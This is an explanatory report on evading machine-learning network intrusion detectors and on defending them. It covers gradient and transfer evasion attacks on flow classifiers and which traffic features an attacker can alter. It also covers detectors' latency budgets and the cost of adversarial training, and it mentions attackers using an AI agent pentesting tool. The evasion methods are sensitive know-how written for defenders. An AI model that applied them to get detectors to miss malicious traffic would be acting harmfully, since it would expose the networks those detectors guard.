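# Lightweight adversarial defences for real-time intrusion detection in enterprise and cloud traffic

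## How does a machine-learning intrusion detector work, and how is it evaded?

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software or a device that monitors traffic or logs and flags malicious activity. A host-based IDS runs on a single machine. A network IDS monitors traffic between machines, so one well-placed installation can cover a whole office or much of a company's cloud. Older systems look for signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known attacks. Signatures raise few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly-based detectors model normal behaviour and flag departures from it, which catches some new attacks but also flags a good deal of unusual, harmless activity. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attribute the move to machine learning to the upkeep of hand-written rules,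 because experts have to keep revising them and detection can get worse over time.

Attackers control their own traffic, so they can alter it until a trained model classifies it as benign. Researchers have proposed many defences, most of which require extra computation. Some of this computation happens during training, which is occasional and offline, but some is added to every decision, and a detector on a busy link makes a great many.

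### From packets to an alert

Suppose an attacker's machine opens a connection to a company's server and sends ten packets of 500 bytes, one per second, while the server replies. A program called a flow exporter (such as Argus, CIC-FlowMeter or nProbe) summarises all the packets exchanged in this connection as one record, called a flow. For the attacker's side, the record gives a duration of 9 seconds, 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a rate of about 1.1 packets per second. It also holds the number and size of the replies, the protocol, and the port numbers, which identify the service at each end. These entries are the features the detector uses. The record omits the packets' contents, which keeps it small. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) assumes a detector that uses flow records because it handles high-speed traffic efficiently.

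Preprocessing code then rescales the numbers, often to between 0 and 1, and converts categories such as the protocol into numbers. The classifier takes the resulting list and returns a label or a score. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert or blocks the connection. A lower threshold raises attack recall, the share of malicious flows that the detector flags, but also raises the false positive rate, the share of benign flows wrongly flagged. On a network with ten million benign flows a day, even a false positive rate of 0.1% means 10,000 false alarms a day.

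The classifier can be almost any kind of machine-learning model. Debicha and colleagues favour random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, because these models do well on tabular data and need less computation than deep neural networks. At the other extreme, in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) converts each flow record to text and uses a fine-tuned large language model to label it.

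Engineers can put the detector in the traffic path ("inline") or feed it a copy of the traffic. An inline detector can drop packets before they arrive, and products that do this are usually called intrusion prevention systems. An inline detector also delays legitimate traffic, so the time limit on each decision is tight. A detector that works on a copy adds no delay, but if it is slow, its alerts come late, and if it falls far enough behind, it starts to miss packets. It cannot stop the traffic it is examining, though it can signal a firewall to block later traffic.

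Flow records make inline detection harder because a record is complete only when the connection ends or the exporter cuts the record off, and by then the attack may be over. An inline flow classifier therefore has to work from a partial record or act on the attacker's next connection.

Researchers rarely have labelled traffic from a live company network, so most of them train and test on public datasets. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, from Canada's Communications Security Establishment and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains benign and attack traffic from a simulated company network on Amazon's cloud. UNSW-NB15 contains normal traffic and nine families of attack that researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra generated in a laboratory. Both datasets have flaws that can make a detector seem better than it is.

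### What counts as an evasion

An evasion attack changes malicious input after the model is trained, so that the model classifies it as benign. (Corrupting the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.) Write $x$ for the list of features of a malicious flow, $f$ for the classifier and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. The attack succeeds if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

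The altered input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, no single feature may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the straight-line distance between the old and new records. Li considers $L_\infty$ bounds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 on rescaled features, so the smallest bound lets each feature change by up to 5% of its range.

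Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is small when the output matches the true label $y$ and large when it does not. To find a good $\delta$, an attacker can keep the model fixed and change the input to increase the loss. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) expresses this as maximising $\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y)$ subject to $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each feature, the direction in which a small change raises the loss.

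The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big).$$

Only the sign of each gradient entry counts, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

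$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves the result back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original record whenever a step takes it further away. PGD usually finds stronger adversarial examples than FGSM because it can follow a curved loss surface that FGSM treats as flat. Ten PGD steps need ten gradient computations instead of FGSM's one, and defenders must do this extra computation too if they use PGD to generate adversarial examples during training.

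Both formulas assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't know these and so cannot compute the gradient directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, crafts adversarial examples against it and sends them to the real detector, hoping that two models trained for the same task make similar mistakes. This also works on classifiers that have no gradient, such as decision trees. Ennaji and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthi and colleagues, who computed adversarial changes on a neural network and used them against a random forest in an industrial control system. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends variants to the real detector, observes its outputs and keeps the variants that work.

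Ennaji and colleagues rate the real-world feasibility of query-based attacks as low, because sending many queries takes time and is easy to notice. They rate transfer attacks as medium, because the substitute model may be a poor match for its target.

### Why traffic is not like an image

Researchers first developed these methods for images, where every feature is a pixel on the same scale and nearly any combination of pixel values is still an image. Flow records are much more constrained. A duration is continuous, a packet count is a whole number, a TCP flag (a control bit that helps open, run or close a connection) is 0 or 1, and a protocol is a category. Features also depend on each other. If the packet count rises and the duration stays the same, the packet rate has to rise too. FGSM doesn't enforce these constraints, so it can return a record with 10.3 packets, a TCP flag of 0.5 and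 a packet rate that no real connection could produce.

Even the bound $\varepsilon$ is a poor measure of how easily an attacker can make a change. In RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices that Li uses, the service feature has 66 possible values, which the preprocessing numbers and scales to about 0.015 apart. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 therefore permits a jump of three places along an arbitrarily ordered list of services, but forbids setting a single flag.

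To evade a detector on a real network, an attacker needs a feasible perturbation, which is a change they can make to traffic without breaking the attack or violating the protocol. The attacker changes packets, and the flow exporter computes new features from them. Much published work skips this step and edits the features directly. In their review of earlier attacks, Ennaji and colleagues repeatedly criticise experimenters for not explaining how their altered records remained valid traffic. One attack they discuss applied FGSM to KitNET, a lightweight anomaly detector, and shifted all the features without regard to how they depend on one another. A high success rate in such an experiment shows that the model is fragile, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could exploit that fragility on a real network.

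### Which features an attacker can change

Researchers have tried to define feasibility by sorting features according to how much control the attacker has over them. Li and Debicha et al. both use three groups but assign features to them differently.

| Group | Examples in Debicha and colleagues | Examples in Li |
|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable | Flow duration, packets sent, bytes sent | Packet sizes, TCP flags, window size, destination port, protocol |
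| Indirectly controllable | Total packets, total bytes, packets per second | Flow-wide timing statistics, flow rates |
| Uncontrollable | Packets and bytes sent back, protocol, port numbers | Bytes sent back, server response measurements |

The ten-packet connection from before shows how the groups interact. Debicha and colleagues give three sample manipulations: stretch the gap between packets from 1 second to 1.1, pad each packet from 500 bytes to 520, and add one extra packet. Together they produce a flow of 11 packets, 5,720 bytes and 11 seconds. The sending rate drops from about 1.1 packets per second to exactly 1, although the attacker never set it directly. The server's reply rate also falls if the server sends the same number of packets, because that number is divided by a longer duration.

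The disagreement over ports and protocols probably arises because the sources have different attacks in mind. Someone scanning a network can probe any port, but someone exploiting a flaw in a web server has to use the port on which that server listens. Li counts the delays between the attacker's own packets as directly controllable in two datasets, but treats the averages over both directions in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as indirectly controllable, because they also depend on the server's timing. Calling the server's replies "uncontrollable" is a little too strong, since the attacker can often draw an extra acknowledgement by sending an extra TCP packet.

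The number of features an attacker can directly control ranges from 14 in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to 27 in RT-IoT2022, by Li's count. A defence has to cover changes to these features and the knock-on effects of those changes. Defending against changes that no attacker can make wastes effort and possibly computing time.

### How real is the threat?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a serious case that hardly anyone attacks detectors this way. It argues that actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. Presenting the work in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data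 from a security company's working phishing detector, which had returned uncertain scores for about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these samples resembled nothing in the training set. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that have been around for decades.

The phishing data are limited evidence because they include only pages the model was unsure about. A very effective adversarial example would be confidently classified as benign and so be missing from the data. The study also left open whether real attackers compute gradients, concluding, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

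Their argument from cost is stronger, I think it is fair to say, than their argument from missing incidents.

Attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, which is rarely a gradient method. In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, entrants had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Real systems also have more layers than a laboratory model. Facebook's spam detection mixes machine learning with other techniques at every layer, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom.

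Other papers extend this objection to networks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier assessments overlooked how models change over time, which makes them harder to attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that network IDSs are not designed for outsiders to query. On this view, the practical attack is to change traffic blindly, without knowing the model or seeing its outputs, and most defences against gradient attacks add high overhead for little benefit.

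That is a good reason to distrust white-box success rates as forecasts, but a weaker reason to ignore evasion, because an attacker can work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an alternative in which the attacker tries random changes, keeps the best candidate and repeats. Debicha and colleagues avoid querying the target. Their attacker is an outsider who gathers public information, builds a similar network from commercially available devices, trains a substitute detector on its traffic and changes only what a sender can change. They report successful evasions under these constraints. Ennaji and colleagues doubt that attackers can often build such a substitute, and their doubt seems more justified for a company's own cloud applications than for a smart home with off-the-shelf devices. Li cites a companion paper in which changes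 confined to directly controllable features succeeded more than 60% of the time against language-model detectors on several datasets. That result does not establish whether tree models would do as badly.

Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, concludes that the attacker's marginal cost per target is collapsing. ARTEX, an open-source system released in July 2026, uses AI agents to run a penetration test (a trial break-in) from reconnaissance to data theft with little human involvement, and attackers soon adopted it. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reported the security company CrowdStrike's findings on one campaign, which targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised about 140 in 11 days. The attackers could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour with ARTEX, compared with the 40 at most that a human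 at a keyboard typically issued. Vehent also analyses ARTEX intrusions at South Korean financial institutions, where the requests came from dozens of addresses and no single one looked anomalous.

None of these reports describes an agent evading a machine-learning detector by adversarial perturbation. The intruders used old weaknesses, such as services that returned sensitive records to anyone who supplied the right identifier. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the agents' activity noisy and easy to detect for now, but warns that future tools may prioritise stealth. The agency also says the agents search exhaustively, cost little to run and learn instantly from failure, which are the qualities trial-and-error evasion needs. The contest winner's 320 queries would take eight hours at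 40 attempts an hour, but only about 13 minutes at 1,500 an hour.

The comparison is rough because a command differs from a query, and a contest detector returns its verdict while a network IDS normally keeps it private. How much an attacker can learn depends partly on where the detector sits. An attacker can infer an inline detector's decision when it drops a connection, but learns almost nothing from a detector that inspects a copy of the traffic and alerts an analyst until somebody acts. For most networks, then, the attacker worth planning for has limited knowledge, makes feasible changes and can make many attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common, and such a defence may also need fewer resources to run.

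## How much time does a detector have for each decision?

A detector must meet limits on both latency, the time from an item's arrival to the decision on it, and throughput, the number of items processed per second. Suppose a detector waits several seconds for a connection to develop and then takes 5 microseconds (µs) to classify it. A defence that adds 50 µs of computation barely changes the latency but cuts the throughput by about 90%. The computing time available for each decision therefore depends on whether the detector classifies packets, flows, web requests or log events, and on how many arrive per second.

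### The budget for a packet

The shortest frame that Ethernet allows is 64 bytes. Each frame also needs 8 bytes to mark its start and a gap of at least 12 bytes before the next one, so it takes up 84 bytes of the link's capacity. Carle, Gallenmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Measurements*, a lecture at the Technical University of Munich, call the omission of these 20 bytes a common mistake. With them, a 100 Gb/s link carries at most

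$$\frac{100 \times 10^9}{84 \times 8} \approx 148.8 \text{ million packets per second},$$

or one every 6.7 nanoseconds (ns). A processor core running at 3.26 GHz completes about 22 cycles in that time, which is too few even to receive a packet.

Engineers therefore divide the traffic among many cores. In *Tuning a VPP Data Plane to 100GbE Line Rate*, Haryachyy (2026) measured a packet filter that received 142 million packets per second on 26 cores, which gave each core 597 cycles per packet. Receiving a packet, checking it against the filter's rules (only 74 cycles) and dropping it took 346 cycles in total. That left 251 cycles, or 77 ns, which is about as long as one fetch from main memory. A very small decision tree might run in that time, but a neural network would not.

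Counting spare cycles also overstates how much extra work a server can do. With 16 cores, the same server processed only 88 million packets per second, although by Haryachyy's cycle count the cores could have processed about 150 million. The network card's receive queues overflowed before the cores could empty them.

The 6.7 ns is the interval between packet arrivals. A switch chip can spend longer than that on each packet because it works on many at once, like an assembly line. *In-Network Volumetric DDoS Victim Identification Using Programmable Commodity Switches* (2021) describes a switch that took about 200 ns to forward a packet and roughly 100 ns more when it also looked for the targets of flooding attacks. *Genos* (2024) turns an anomaly detector into rules that a switch can match against packets. It handled 100 Gb/s of traffic with a latency of 0.74 µs, while a fast software detector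 in the same comparison reached 12.65 Gb/s with a latency of 47 milliseconds (ms).

This speed restricts what the chip can compute. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *CATO* that many programmable switches have no floating-point arithmetic, multiplication or loops. A defence on a switch has to consist of simple operations and table lookups that engineers prepare in advance, so it cannot run a model repeatedly on the same packet.

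Most links carry far fewer packets per second than the worst case because most packets are longer than the minimum size. *Advancements in Traffic Processing Using Programmable Hardware Flow Offload* (Deri, Cardigliano and Fusco, 2024) puts typical traffic on 100 Gb/s links in data centres and campuses at 5 to 10 million packets per second, or one every 100 to 200 ns. An operator who plans for typical traffic has 15 to 30 times as long to process each packet as one who plans for the worst case, but an attacker can send minimum-size packets on purpose.

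### Flows, web requests and log events

A flow detector makes one decision for many packets. *Count-Min sketches for Telemetry* (2024) uses statistics from a Polish university campus, where the average flow had 78.5 packets and 68,410 bytes. At 70% load, a 100 Gb/s link with such traffic carries about 127,750 flows per second, or one every 7.8 µs. If 26 cores share the work, each has about 200 µs per flow. Receiving 78 packets at Haryachyy's 346 cycles each would take only 8 µs of this, though computing features takes longer than dropping packets.

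Deri and colleagues' experience suggests a similar rate. They estimate 5,000 to 10,000 active flows per Gb/s, with 10% of flows starting or ending each second, or 50,000 to 100,000 new flows per second on a full 100 Gb/s link. (They also write that such a link has up to 10 million active flows, but their per-Gb/s estimate implies at most one million.) New flows per second affected their traffic monitor's performance more than packets per second did, because the monitor must create a memory entry for each new flow and inspect its first packets closely.

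Most flows are also smaller than the average. In the campus data, 47.8% of flows had a single packet and 65% had at most two, while a few very large flows carried most of the traffic. A network scan or a flood of short connections can therefore multiply the number of decisions without adding much data.

For web requests, processor time is a more useful budget than the interval between arrivals, because a large operator spreads requests over many servers. Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. Its *Making WAF ML models go brrr* (2024) gives an average of 9.5 million requests per second through the machine-learning part of its web application firewall (WAF), at 275 µs each. If all of that is processor time, it keeps about 2,600 cores busy, and a defence that added 100 µs to every request would need another 950. *Detect malicious attacks at 84M RPS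 with ML under 500us* (2025), by Denzil Correa of Cloudflare, gives a rate of 84 million requests per second in its title. At that rate, the same 100 µs would need 8,400 more cores.

Log analysis usually has more time because it runs outside the traffic path and doesn't delay traffic. A company that collects 100 million log events a day receives about 1,160 per second on average, or one every 0.86 ms.

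### Waiting, computing and responding

Researchers do not agree on what latency includes. Dash and Acken (2026), in *Intrusion Detection Latency*, reviewed 90 papers on IDSs and found that "latency" could mean inference time, communication time, computation time or a combination of them. Two papers that both report a latency of 1 ms may have measured different things. Dash and Acken propose a sum of three parts:

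$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{attacker}} + L_{\text{IDS}} + L_{\text{response}} .$$

The researchers divide latency into three parts. The attacker controls the first, the IDS determines the second, and the third covers what happens after detection. The second part is divided further by where the IDS runs, because a detector on an edge device has different delays from one in a distant cloud. The researchers also found that existing datasets lack some of the timestamps needed to calculate latency in full, which helps explain why so many papers report only accuracy.

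The time before a flow detector responds can be divided into collecting packets, computing features, queueing and running the model. Wan and colleagues measured most of this time with CATO, their system for finding combinations of features and numbers of packets that give accurate predictions with low overhead. CATO builds and runs each candidate to measure it. They report end-to-end latency, from the first packet's arrival to the prediction, separately from execution time, which counts only the processor's work. None of their three tasks was intrusion detection, but the steps are the same.

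In one task, a random forest classified connected devices into 28 types. With ten features from the first 10 packets, it took 7.9 seconds to reach a prediction and had an F1 score of 0.970 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). CATO found other features that needed only the first 3 packets, which cut the latency to 0.1 seconds and raised the F1 score slightly, to 0.979. Waiting for the connection to end took several minutes, while the processor's work took microseconds.

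Nearly all of the latency was thus time between packets, which the sender controls. In the earlier ten-packet example, an attacker who stretches the gaps from 1 second to 1.1 delays the tenth packet, and therefore the decision, from 9 seconds to 9.9. No plausible speedup of the model could make up for the extra 0.9 seconds, but a detector that decides after 3 packets would avoid most of the wait.

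A detector that waits for many packets often has to wait until the connection ends. In Cloudflare's *Measuring characteristics of TCP connections at Internet scale*, the median connection had 12 packets from the server to the client, although the mean was about 240. A detector that needs 50 packets could not decide on most such connections until they had ended.

The processing needed for feature extraction is easy to underestimate because it is not the sum of what each feature needs separately. Computing the average TCP window size and counting acknowledgements both require parsing the packet as far as its TCP header, so once one is extracted, the other needs little extra processing. In an experiment with 3,200 combinations, Wan and colleagues found one set of features that needed less processing to extract from 50 packets than another did from 30. When they had CATO measure only the model's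 inference time, it found worse combinations, and they warn that this measure can underestimate the processing actually required.

This makes percentages hard to interpret. A defence that doubles inference time may reduce the whole system's throughput by much less than half if feature extraction takes most of the processor's time. A defence that needs an extra feature can slow the system down without changing the model's speed.

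### Why a small slowdown can cause a long delay

Carle and colleagues estimate that 3,000 cycles of processing take only about 1 µs, while a packet can spend several microseconds in buffers. The wait depends on how close the detector is to its capacity.

A standard formula gives a rough idea. Suppose flows arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and a single processor can handle $\mu$ per second on average, with processing times that vary at random (exponentially, in the formula's standard form). The mean time in the system, including the processing itself, is

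$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

When 8,000 flows arrive per second and the detector can process 10,000, the mean delay is 1/2,000 of a second, or 0.5 ms. A defence that raises the average processing time from 100 µs to about 118 µs reduces capacity to 8,500 flows per second and raises the mean delay to 1/500 of a second, or 2 ms. The extra 18 µs of computation per flow therefore adds 1.5 ms to the mean delay.

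The slowest decisions are delayed more. The p99 latency, which 99% of items stay under, is about 4.6 times the mean in this model and rises from 2.3 ms to 9.2 ms.

On a quieter link carrying 2,000 flows per second, the same defence would raise the mean delay only from 0.125 ms to 0.154 ms. During a burst of 9,000 flows per second, the original detector could keep up, with a mean delay of 1 ms, but the defended one would fall behind by 500 flows every second. After a minute, 30,000 flows would be waiting and a new arrival would wait about 3.5 seconds. A real detector might well run out of buffer space before then and start to lose traffic.

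The formula is only an approximation. Delays are shorter if every flow takes the same time or several cores share a queue, and longer if traffic arrives in bursts. In *Every request, every microsecond*, Cloudflare describes a service that supplied features to its bot-detection models. As engineers added features and traffic grew, the cache became less effective and the median latency rose from around 200 µs to 500 µs, while the p99 latency reached roughly 10 ms at peak times. This p99 was 20 times the median, compared with less than 7 times under the formula's assumptions.

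### More throughput from batches, at the price of waiting

A detector can often process more items per second by handling them in batches, because some overhead occurs only once per batch. For example, a hypothetical graphics processor (GPU) might need 1 ms to start a job and 10 µs for each flow in it. It could process about 990 flows per second one at a time, or 50,000 per second in batches of 100, with each batch taking 2 ms.

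However, the flows must wait for the batch to fill. At 8,000 arrivals per second, the first flow in each batch waits about 12.4 ms and the average flow about 6.2 ms, before the 2 ms of processing. At 80 arrivals per second, the first flow would wait more than a second, so engineers normally set a time limit after which the GPU processes a partial batch.

Packet handling has the same trade-off. Carle and colleagues report that the latency of a software switch that processed packets in batches was spread fairly evenly up to about 70 µs. A program that checked the network card continuously and used very small batches took between 9 and 11.5 µs, but continuous checking keeps a core busy even when there is little traffic.

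Because of batching, a latency test can also understate how much a defence reduces throughput. Suppose a defence runs the model on 100 altered copies of every flow. The copies form a full batch without any waiting, and the hypothetical GPU returns an answer in 2 ms instead of 1.01 ms. Timing one flow would therefore show that the defence roughly doubles latency. But the GPU can process only 500 flows per second with the defence, compared with 50,000 without it when each batch holds 100 different flows.

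### What operators report

Cloudflare's firewall model scores each request from 1 (likely malicious) to 99 (likely clean). The software counts three-byte sequences in the request and passes the counts to the model. On a laptop, Cloudflare's engineers found that preparing a 1,000-byte request body took 28 µs and running the model took 246 µs. Preparing a 9,482-byte body took 248 µs, about as long as running the model.

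The engineers then replaced slow table lookups, updated the machine-learning library and turned on processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. Preparation time fell to 2.3 µs for the shorter body and 21.5 µs for the longer one, and the model's time fell to 56 µs. Four runs of the improved model would take less time than one run of the original, so ordinary engineering can free enough time for a small ensemble.

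In production, these changes helped cut the average time per request from 1,519 µs to 552 µs. Caching the results for common inputs, so that the software could skip the model when they recurred, cut it to 275 µs. About 70% of lookups found a stored result. An attacker who keeps altering a request produces new inputs that are unlikely to be in the cache, so the 275 µs average probably understates the time needed to process an evasion attempt.

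Cloudflare's bot detection uses decision trees and has a similar budget. In *How Cloudflare runs machine learning inference in microseconds*, Cloudflare (2023) reports that a rewrite reduced the whole module's median latency from 388 to 309 µs and its p99 from 940 to 813 µs. Its engineers decided against batching because they did not want to delay requests. They estimate that the models account for about 15% of the module's latency. If so, doubling the models' work would add roughly 46 µs to the median. The 15% figure may be low, since the rewrite focused on running the models and cut median latency by 20%.

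*Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity* (Starosta, Allen and Varma, 2025) describes a much larger model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) that classifies requests. It took 1,239.67 ms per request on an ordinary processor, 17.8 ms on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and 7.67 ms after further optimisation, including network latency. The model's computation accounted for 3.39 ms of the final figure. After the engineers sped up that computation, splitting the request into tokens became the next bottleneck.

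The post gives a throughput of more than 130 requests per second, almost exactly one divided by 7.67 ms. The test apparently sent one request at a time, so batching might raise the throughput considerably. Starosta and colleagues also say the system avoids queueing delays, but this can hold only at low load. If one GPU served requests singly and 100 arrived per second at random, the queue formula would give a mean delay of about 33 ms, and still about 20 ms if every request took the same time to process.

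The post also reports more than 95% detection accuracy on "adversarial benchmarks", where "adversarial" refers to malicious requests and variants of known threats. Starosta and colleagues describe training attacking and defending models together, which might help against evasion, but they report no false positive rate and no test in which an attacker altered requests to fool this classifier. Their figures are good evidence of how fast a large classifier can run but very little evidence of how well it resists evasion.

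### How much extra work each setting can bear

The last column of the table is estimated from these figures and assumes that the detector has spare capacity at its busiest times. A detector already at 90% of capacity can take on almost no extra work in any of these settings unless the operator adds hardware.

| Setting | Time available | Extra work on every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 6.7 ns between minimum-size packets at 100 Gb/s; total latency below about 1 µs | A few more table lookups; no repeated runs of a model |
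| Network sensor that classifies flows | About 8 µs between flows on a busy 100 Gb/s link, or 200 µs per flow on each of 26 cores | Tens of microseconds, enough for several runs of a small model |
| Web gateway | A few hundred microseconds per request | Tens of microseconds; a large model only for a small share of requests |
| Log analysis | About 1 ms between events at 100 million a day; alerts can often wait for seconds | Hundreds of microseconds on one core, or several milliseconds if many cores share the work |

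## What does adversarial training cost, and does it protect a traffic classifier?

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model with them. This normally doesn't slow the detector's decisions, because the extra computation happens before it goes into service. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes this as shifting the computational effort from operation to an offline phase. That effort is still considerable, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the model.

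### One training step

Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst change an attacker could make within the bound $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an evasion attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the adversarial examples that attack produces. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a realistic neural network, so engineers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD).

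Suppose a batch holds 64 flows and the attack takes $K = 10$ steps. The training program first moves each flow to a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original. For each PGD step, it runs the flows through the model (a forward pass), works backwards to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature (a backward pass), and uses this gradient to alter the flows. After ten steps, it runs the altered flows through the model once more with their true labels, and this time uses the backward pass to adjust the weights.

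The batch therefore needs 11 forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. In general the factor is $K+1$, or $K+2$ if training also includes the unaltered flows. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) put the usual overhead for neural networks at 8 to 10 times in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. The finished model has the same architecture and number of weights as an ordinary one, so it runs at the same speed.

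This procedure needs a gradient, which decision trees lack, so robust training of trees works differently.

### Cheaper ways to train

Taking fewer attack steps reduces the computation. Plain FGSM takes one step ($K = 1$), so each batch needs two passes instead of 11. Random-start FGSM also needs two, but it first adds random noise to the input so that the step starts from a different place each time.

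"Free" adversarial training also saves passes, by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the input, then updating both at once. It replays each batch several times to build up a strong perturbation. If engineers reduce the number of epochs (passes through the training data) to match, the total number of backward passes is close to that of ordinary training.

Other methods keep the single step and add a penalty to the loss. GradAlign, for example, penalises the model when the gradients at two neighbouring inputs point in different directions. This encourages a flatter loss surface, and a single step works well only where the surface is fairly flat. However, computing the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which uses up much of the time saved by taking only one step.

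### Why single-step training can collapse

Single-step training sometimes fails suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model still resists FGSM, the attack used to train it, but loses nearly all its resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports one run on images in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch.

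In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to the fixed size of the FGSM step. If every adversarial example is the same distance from its original, the model can lower its loss by classifying correctly only at that distance. They tested a collapsed model, trained with changes of 8/255 of a pixel's range, against FGSM at other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. If a traffic classifier failed in the same way, an attacker could evade it by padding packets slightly, even though it would catch heavier padding.

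The usual measurements can miss this collapse. Pan saved the model every 100 batches and found that, between two successive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Testing with a weak multi-step attack was also misleading, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the real robustness disappeared. A defender who both trains and tests with FGSM could deploy a collapsed detector without knowing it.

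### What the cheaper methods achieve on images

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods under the same conditions. The results below are for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The figures are means over three runs, with the standard deviation given for AutoAttack.

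| Training method | Training time | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 79.4% | 48.0% ± 0.6 |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 |
| Plain FGSM | 1,996 s | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 |
| Free | 1,979 s | 75.2% | 44.3% ± 0.2 |
| Random-start FGSM | 1,902 s | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 s | 80.5% | 48.6% ± 0.4 |

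LIET, a single-step method that removes label information during training to prevent collapse, came within half a point of PGD in 37% of the time PGD needed. FGSM-RS-CS, a random-start method designed to converge more smoothly, scored about two points lower than PGD and took 26% of the time. Plain random-start FGSM was as fast as FGSM-RS-CS, but its results varied widely from run to run, which is a good reason to avoid it if an engineer can train the model only once.

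Plain FGSM probably scored 37.3% despite the method's collapse because the tested version was saved beforehand. Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. This check takes little compute and is a safeguard for single-step training, though it cannot recover the robustness that further training might have added.

Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's weights during training, also improved robustness with almost no extra computation. PGD training without it took 6,954 seconds and produced a model that scored only 44.3% under AutoAttack.

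These are all image results. Flow records are much more constrained than images, so the ranking may not carry over to traffic. The savings may also matter less for traffic classifiers, which are often small networks that train quickly.

### Two recent attempts to prevent collapse

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, varies the step size according to the shape of the loss surface. It compares the slope of the loss before the attack step with the slope after it. Suppose the slope has halved over a step of size $\alpha_0$. If it continues to fall at the same rate, it will reach zero at $2\alpha_0$, which is where the loss peaks and where the attack should stop. More generally, if the slope after the step is a fraction $v$ of the slope before, the estimated peak is at

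$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v},$$

up to a fixed maximum. The program keeps a running average of $v$ and then moves each feature by a random amount between 0 and $\alpha^{*}$. The model therefore meets adversarial examples at many distances and cannot specialise in one.

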